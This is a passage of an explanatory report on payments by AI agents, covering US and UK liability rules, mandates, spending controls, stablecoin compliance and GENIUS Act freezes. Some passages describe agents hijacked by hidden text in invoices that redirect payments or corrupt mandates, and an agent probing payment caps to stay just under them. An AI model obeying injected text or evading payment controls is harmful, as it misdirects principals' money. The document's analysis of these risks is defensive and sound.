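A consumer who reports an unauthorised debit card payment or bank transfer within two days of discovering it can lose at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for reports within 60 days, and after that there is no limit. The bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the payment. But the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) notes that a consumer who gives a card or login to another person may bear the whole loss if that person spends more than the consumer allowed.

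It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as that other person. If it does, and the shopping agent pays $900 by debit card, the customer could owe $900 instead of $50, even if the mandate clearly set a $120 limit. The bank would have refused the payment if it had checked the mandate. Mandates may therefore protect American consumers better by letting banks refuse such payments than by proving afterwards that the agent exceeded its limit.

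The exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the other person's payments are no longer authorised. A customer who cancels an agent through the platform may think this ends the agent's authority to make payments, but the bank could argue that nobody notified it. Platforms could avoid this dispute by automatically notifying the bank of every cancellation.

The exception is even less clear when an outsider hijacks the agent. It doesn't apply if someone obtained the card or login through fraud or robbery, but here the customer willingly gave the agent access, and the outsider may never have seen the card details. A court could reasonably treat the hijacking either as fraud or as an agent exceeding its authority.

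Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit does not cover payments by someone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. An agent with a valid credential looks authorised even when it is buying the wrong thing. The card networks' own rules usually protect customers from unauthorised payments more than the law does. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that newer payment systems such as x402 may not offer the same protection, and it is uncertain how far the federal rules apply to cryptocurrency. The association represents banks, which would save money if courts read the exceptions to liability limits broadly, but it presents these questions as unresolved. It expects no quick change in the law and suggests that the industry write its own rules.

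### What Britain is asking

British payment firms generally bear the cost of unauthorised payments, but it is difficult to decide what the customer authorised. A person who gives an agent £100 a month to spend has not approved any particular purchase.

The rules on authentication also fit agents badly. Payment firms must normally check at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something the customer has, and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint, which an agent doesn't have.

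The Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agents, but proposes no answer. The government has already committed to start repealing the detailed authentication rules so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write more flexible ones. The government is also considering giving payment-initiation firms the right to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments. The idea comes from plans for recurring bank payments, but it is very close to an open mandate for an agent.

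The consultation's proposals would not cover all stablecoin payments. The government intends to apply its payment rules to coins issued in Britain, and perhaps to coins from countries whose regulation it formally recognises. Transfers of other foreign coins would stay outside those rules. Unless Britain recognises the American rules, its decisions about consent and liability would probably not apply to an agent that pays in USDC.

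FCA executive director Sheldon Mills led a review of AI in retail finance that should prompt the regulator to re-examine its perimeter, according to Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*. Mills also recommended an "agentic supervisory model", which would materially change how the FCA regulates but, like re-examining the perimeter, would not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

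The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests asking separately whether the customer gave the agent authority at all and whether each payment stayed within that authority. The company that deployed the agent might bear some responsibility for whether payments stayed within it. AP2's open and closed mandates would provide evidence on both questions. The firm also expects Britain to extend its reimbursement scheme to customers whose agents were manipulated, which would help when a fraudster deceives the agent but not the customer.

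### The four agents

Mandates work best for the delegated agent, because the principal is real, wants the limits to work and can explain what went wrong. The remaining weakness is that instructions can be too vague to check. Software can easily check a purchase against "one pair of size 9 running shoes", but it can't reliably test whether a purchase matches "something nice for my sister". Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable worried that customers would drift towards such open-ended requests without understanding what they had agreed to.

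Whether a mandate stops a hijacked agent's payment depends on how narrow the mandate is. When hidden text in an invoice redirects the accounts agent's payment, the bank will refuse it if the mandate names the supplier's account. If the mandate allows any supplier up to £10,000, the payment will pass with valid signatures. Timing also matters because the agent drafts the mandate. An outsider who hijacks the agent early enough can have the wrong account written into the mandate before the finance manager sees it. If the manager approves it without noticing, the signed mandate will be evidence that the company authorised the stolen payment.

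A launderer can meet all of these requirements by signing a mandate for the agent to follow. If the launderer also controls the shop, both sides can sign valid records of a sale that never took place. A false principal, such as a shell company with a hidden owner, can also sign. The signatures may still help investigators later because they tie one key to many payments. Once investigators had linked that key to a launderer, the launderer would find it hard to deny making those payments.

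The ownerless agent has nobody to sign a new mandate when the old one expires, so it would gradually lose access to shops and banks that require one. Sellers that accept x402 payments don't have to ask for a mandate. Participants at the roundtable expected most shops to require some form of certification eventually, which would limit uncertified agents to the remaining sellers. An ownerless agent that buys only data and computing power may find everything it needs from those sellers.

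## Limits, screening and freezes built into agent payments, 2025–2026

If a seller accepts a payment without asking for a mandate, someone else has to stop it, such as the principal's wallet software, the agent platform, a bank or the stablecoin's issuer. Most of their controls act before the payment settles, whereas a suspicious activity report would usually come too late to stop it.

| Control | Who operates it | What it needs to know | How it fails |
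|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | the principal, through a wallet, platform or bank | the amount and the agent's earlier spending | the agent splits a purchase, or a thief stays under the cap for weeks |
| Approved payees | the principal, through a wallet, platform or bank | each payee's real account | an outsider adds a payee or takes over a supplier's account |
| Delay above a set amount | the wallet, platform or bank | the amount, and whom to ask | nobody looks at the payment during the delay |
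| Sanctions screening | banks, wallet companies and stablecoin issuers | names, owners or wallet addresses | the payee uses an unlisted company or a new wallet |
| Revocation | the principal or the platform | that something is wrong with the agent | payments the agent has already signed still go through |
| Freeze | the stablecoin issuer | which address holds the money | the thief has already swapped it for another token |

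### A weekend with a hijacked agent

Suppose the manufacturer's accounts agent can spend from a wallet containing $200,000. An outsider hijacks the agent on Friday evening, and nobody notices until Monday morning. Without limits, the thief can take everything. A cap of $10,000 per calendar day limits the loss to $40,000, since the cap resets three times before Monday morning. If the wallet can pay only approved suppliers, the thief gets nothing without control of a supplier's account. A 72-hour hold on first payments to new payees would also prevent the theft, provided someone checks the queue on Monday.

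All this assumes the agent can't change its own limits. If it can raise the cap or add a supplier, anyone who hijacks it can too.

These controls do much less against a launderer's own agent, because the launderer chooses the settings. A platform could impose its own cap or delay, but a delay helps mainly when a victim might complain before it ends, and a launderer moving drug money can usually wait three days.

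### Keeping the language model out of the approval

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), divides a payment into intent, authorisation and settlement. Agents are useful at the intent stage, where they work out what the user wants and turn it into tasks. Authorisation depends on deterministic rules, which always give the same answer to the same request, whereas an AI agent's behaviour is probabilistic. Settlement has to be final and stay under control. Davidovic and Tourpe think agents can add value if firms use them selectively and preserve these properties.

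In the manufacturer's case, the agent would read an invoice, decide that it was due and request the payment. As in AP2, ordinary software would then check the request, here by comparing the supplier's account with the approved list.

This seems right for theft, but a launderer can learn fixed rules and work around them. An agent could send increasingly large payments until one failed, then stay just below that amount. Fixed rules also can't detect a sham invoice from an approved supplier.

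### Compliance checks inside a stablecoin payment

See and Tan (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*, built a small working version of this idea. See works at Singapore's central bank and Tan at its Infocomm Media Development Authority, though they write in a personal capacity. Their system has a buyer's agent, a seller's agent and a compliance agent that sits between them:

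1. The buyer's agent signs a payment authorisation, much as in x402.
2. The compliance agent submits it to a smart contract called a policy wrapper, instead of sending the money directly.
3. The contract checks the payment against sanctions and source-of-funds rules.
4. Each check returns pass, fail or pending, and the blockchain records the result.
5. If every check returns a pass, the payment settles immediately.

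See and Tan demonstrated two scenarios. In one, the payment met all the conditions and settled at once. In the other, the payment exceeded the threshold above which the buyer had to show where the money came from, so it was left pending and no money moved. The compliance agent then proposed splitting the payment. The first part met the existing conditions and settled, while another smart contract held the rest in escrow. After the buyer submitted a statement about the source of the funds, the compliance agent released the rest.

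The split resembles structuring, but the system links the two parts and holds the second until the evidence arrives. The first part is released before then, so a buyer who never intended to provide evidence could collect a series of first parts by starting a new purchase each time, unless the rules applied to their total.

The demonstrations show that the design can run. See and Tan report no attempt to deceive the compliance agent or submit a false statement, and they give no figures for speed, cost or wrongly refused payments. Like an agent's credential, the statement about the source of funds is only as reliable as whoever vouches for it.

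A larger problem is that the wrapper checks only payments sent through it, so a launderer holding ordinary stablecoins can transfer them directly. The token standards that See and Tan mention would close this gap by putting identity and permission checks into the transfer itself. But sellers and wallets would have to adopt those tokens, and people who wanted to avoid the checks could keep using others.

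The design also conflicts with the secrecy of suspicious activity reports, because a launderer can see from a pending result on a public blockchain which check held up the payment.

### What the GENIUS Act asks of issuers

A stablecoin issuer usually controls the smart contract that records who holds its tokens, so unlike a separate wrapper, it may be able to block a wallet address from using the token, which freezes the money there. Some issuers can also "burn" tokens by sending them to an address that nobody can use, and issue replacements to victims.

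The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, makes this ability a legal requirement for issuers of payment stablecoins in the United States. They must be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, and to obey orders from courts or federal agencies to freeze, seize or burn tokens. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (April 2026) proposed the detailed rules. Issuers would need AML and sanctions programmes, and would have to keep records and report suspicious activity. FinCEN would apply the same lighter enforcement standard it has proposed for banks.

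The proposal distinguishes between the primary market, where the issuer deals directly with someone, and the secondary market, where others transfer the tokens among themselves. An agent buying data over x402 is in the secondary market. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) notes that the proposal also covers unlawful transactions there.

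Sanctions law is particularly demanding. According to FinCEN and OFAC, an American issuer that lets a sanctioned person use its smart contract provides that person with a prohibited service. The issuer can be liable even if it had no reason to know. The ban also covers companies at least half owned by sanctioned people, even if those companies are not on a sanctions list. An issuer can easily block a listed address, but a new address doesn't show a name or an owner. OFAC does consider the quality of an issuer's compliance programme when setting a penalty.

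### Why the issuer identifies so few people

Stablecoin issuers would have to police everyone who uses their tokens but identify only those who deal with them directly. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), which FinCEN and four other agencies proposed in June, would require an issuer to collect a customer's name, address, identification number and date of birth or formation before opening an account. Holding the tokens or using the smart contract would not by itself make someone a customer.

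Most issuers deal mainly with exchanges and other large companies. Suppose an issuer sells $10 million of tokens to an exchange, a research agent's platform buys $500 of them from the exchange, and the agent uses them to pay a data seller. The exchange should identify the platform, but the issuer need not know that the platform, the agent or the seller exists. The issuer could still freeze any of their wallets.

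The agencies reasoned that a smart contract doesn't collect the information needed to verify anyone's identity. If every transfer created a customer, issuers would have to identify token users worldwide, which the agencies considered "nearly impossible" and potentially crippling for the industry. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) notes that the agencies rejected this broader duty only preliminarily and asked for comments on it.

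They are probably right about the practical difficulty, and a worldwide register of token holders would also be a tempting target for hackers. But the decision leaves identification to exchanges and wallet companies, and an agent that receives tokens from another agent into its own wallet may never deal with either. The issuer might still check someone who redeems tokens with it directly, since that person could become its customer at that point, but most people redeem through an exchange.

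These rules are not yet in force. The Act and a rule that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) finalised in October 2026 both take effect on 18 January 2027. The OCC rule covers areas including reserves, redemption and custody, and leaves AML and sanctions to a separate rule, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The Treasury does not appear to have finalised either of its proposals by early December. The April proposal would apply 12 months after its final version, so the Act will probably be in force for most of 2027 without it. Issuers already have AML duties as money transmitters, which makes the gap less serious.

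FinCEN has abandoned a six-year-old plan to apply the travel rule to much smaller cross-border transfers and to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. Issuers will therefore have more power to stop payments but little more information about who is making them.

### How much money freezes catch

American authorities have seized large sums in stablecoins. In June 2025 the Justice Department filed a forfeiture case against more than $225.3 million that it linked to investment scams, its largest seizure of this kind. It was able to seize the money even though the alleged laundering network had made hundreds of thousands of transactions. In February 2026 federal prosecutors in North Carolina announced the seizure of another $61 million.

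These amounts are still small compared with what victims lose. Americans reported losing $5.8 billion to cryptocurrency investment schemes in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026). The $225.3 million is about 4% of that, though some or all of it may have come from victims in other years.

Between January 2015 and November 2025, FinCEN received about 55,000 suspicious activity reports that named a stablecoin. Over the same period, OFAC received about 5,800 reports of blocked property and 3,000 of rejected transactions that named one. Firms therefore filed about six suspicious activity reports for each report that they had blocked or rejected something. The comparison is loose because OFAC's figures cover only sanctions, and neither agency's count shows how much money was involved or how quickly anyone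 acted.

Speed probably matters more than the totals suggest. Suppose a thief takes $50,000 in stablecoins at 9 a.m., the victim reports it at 11, and the issuer freezes the wallet at 3 p.m. The freeze catches the full amount if the thief is still holding the stablecoins while waiting for a broker, but it catches nothing if the thief's agent exchanged them for ether at 9:01, because ether has no issuer that can freeze it.

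According to an indictment of two operators of Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange under American sanctions, they moved its stablecoins to a new wallet every day to avoid detection by blockchain analytics firms. An AI agent could use a new wallet for every payment. But the public ledger shows each transfer, so the stablecoin's issuer can still freeze the latest wallet if its software traces the money fast enough.

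Criminals also tend to come back to stablecoins, which the U.S. Treasury says they often use in the last stage of laundering because the brokers who turn cryptocurrency into cash prefer them. An issuer that misses the money in the first minute may therefore get another chance weeks later, if investigators have traced it through the swaps.

### The industry's case and the case against

At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026, Heath Tarbert of Circle, which issues USDC, argued that AI agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Lawmakers asked Circle about smart-contract settlement and the identity controls needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

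Programmability is a better argument for stablecoins than round-the-clock service, which FedNow also offers. It lets a payment carry its own conditions, as in See and Tan's escrow. Banks are interested in tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits in the form of digital tokens. These could let customers whom a bank has already identified attach similar conditions to their payments.

The most immediate objection to stronger controls is that they will stop honest payments. A customer whose card is declined can usually try again. A frozen wallet is worse, especially if a platform keeps all its clients' money in it. A freeze over one client's stolen $5,000 could then stop every other client's agents from paying, much as the Synapse bankruptcy cut off people who had done nothing wrong. Giving each client a separate wallet would avoid this. Issuers can also reverse a mistaken freeze, which they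 can't do with a settled blockchain payment.

But an innocent holder may struggle to get a mistaken freeze lifted. The issuer has no account for the holder and may not know the holder's name, so it has little commercial reason to respond. It also has reason to freeze when in doubt, because it faces penalties for letting a sanctioned payment through and loses almost nothing by stopping a stranger's. A deadline for reviewing each freeze, with compensation for unjustified ones, would help balance these incentives.

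Freezes also concentrate power. USDC dominates x402 payments, so Circle could halt much of that traffic by itself or on a government order. Defenders can reply that banks have always frozen accounts and that the Act requires issuers to obey only lawful orders. They can also say that dissatisfied users can choose another token, but this is not very convincing because every issuer permitted under the Act must have the same power. Federal agencies can also issue orders without a judge's prior approval. Users can go to court afterwards and sometimes win, as the Tornado Cash litigation shows, but that case took more than two years.

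Privacy is harder to protect when software records its checks in public. The U.S. Treasury accepts that people have lawful reasons to hide blockchain payments, such as keeping their wealth, business dealings or charitable donations private. See and Tan plausibly argue that informal checks outside the blockchain can lead firms to demand too much identity data. But in their own demonstration, the blockchain records a source-of-funds statement and links it to the buyer's identity. A better version would publish only proof that the buyer passed the checks and leave the documents with a regulated firm.

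Criminals can also move to systems without these controls. Some exchanges operate from countries with weak rules or none, and a stablecoin issuer that works for launderers won't freeze their tokens. One Russian entity created a rouble-backed stablecoin to evade sanctions, and a British-registered exchange with Iranian connections issued its own stablecoin.

The alternatives also have chokepoints. Mixers (services like Tornado Cash) have sent about $1.6 billion since May 2020 to more than 50 bridges, which are services that move value between blockchains. According to the U.S. Treasury, more than $900 million of that went to a single bridge, which had already faced scrutiny for not intervening when North Korean hackers used it. The authorities can put pressure on a service that handles over half of this money, at least until users find another.

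### Whether blocking works better than reporting

Blocking avoids the delay. It also gives firms less reason to raise false alarms, because a firm loses business when it refuses a paying customer, while an unnecessary report takes only the time to write. But a wrong block does much more harm than a wrong report, so the test for blocking has to be far more accurate.

The payment firm in the earlier example flagged 900 criminal payments and 99,990 honest ones a day. If it blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 111 honest payments for each criminal one. To stop only one honest payment for each criminal one, while still catching the same 900, it would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%. Automatic blocking is therefore sensible for clear violations, such as a payment over the cap or to a listed address. For payments that only look suspicious, a short delay is usually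 better, as long as a competent person or system reviews them.

Controls that block payments differ in how much they depend on identity. A spending cap works on a delegated or hijacked agent even when the principal is unknown, because it only compares an amount with a limit. An approved list needs the right account for each supplier. Sanctions screening depends heavily on identity, and it fails against hidden owners for the same reason it failed when BNP Paribas sent money for the Dubai company.

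The issuer can freeze a criminal or ownerless agent's wallet without knowing who launched the agent. It only needs to know which wallet to freeze and have grounds to act. But an address alone doesn't reveal that its money is criminal. Someone first has to link the address to a crime, usually a victim, an exchange or an investigator working from the records and reports that other firms have filed.
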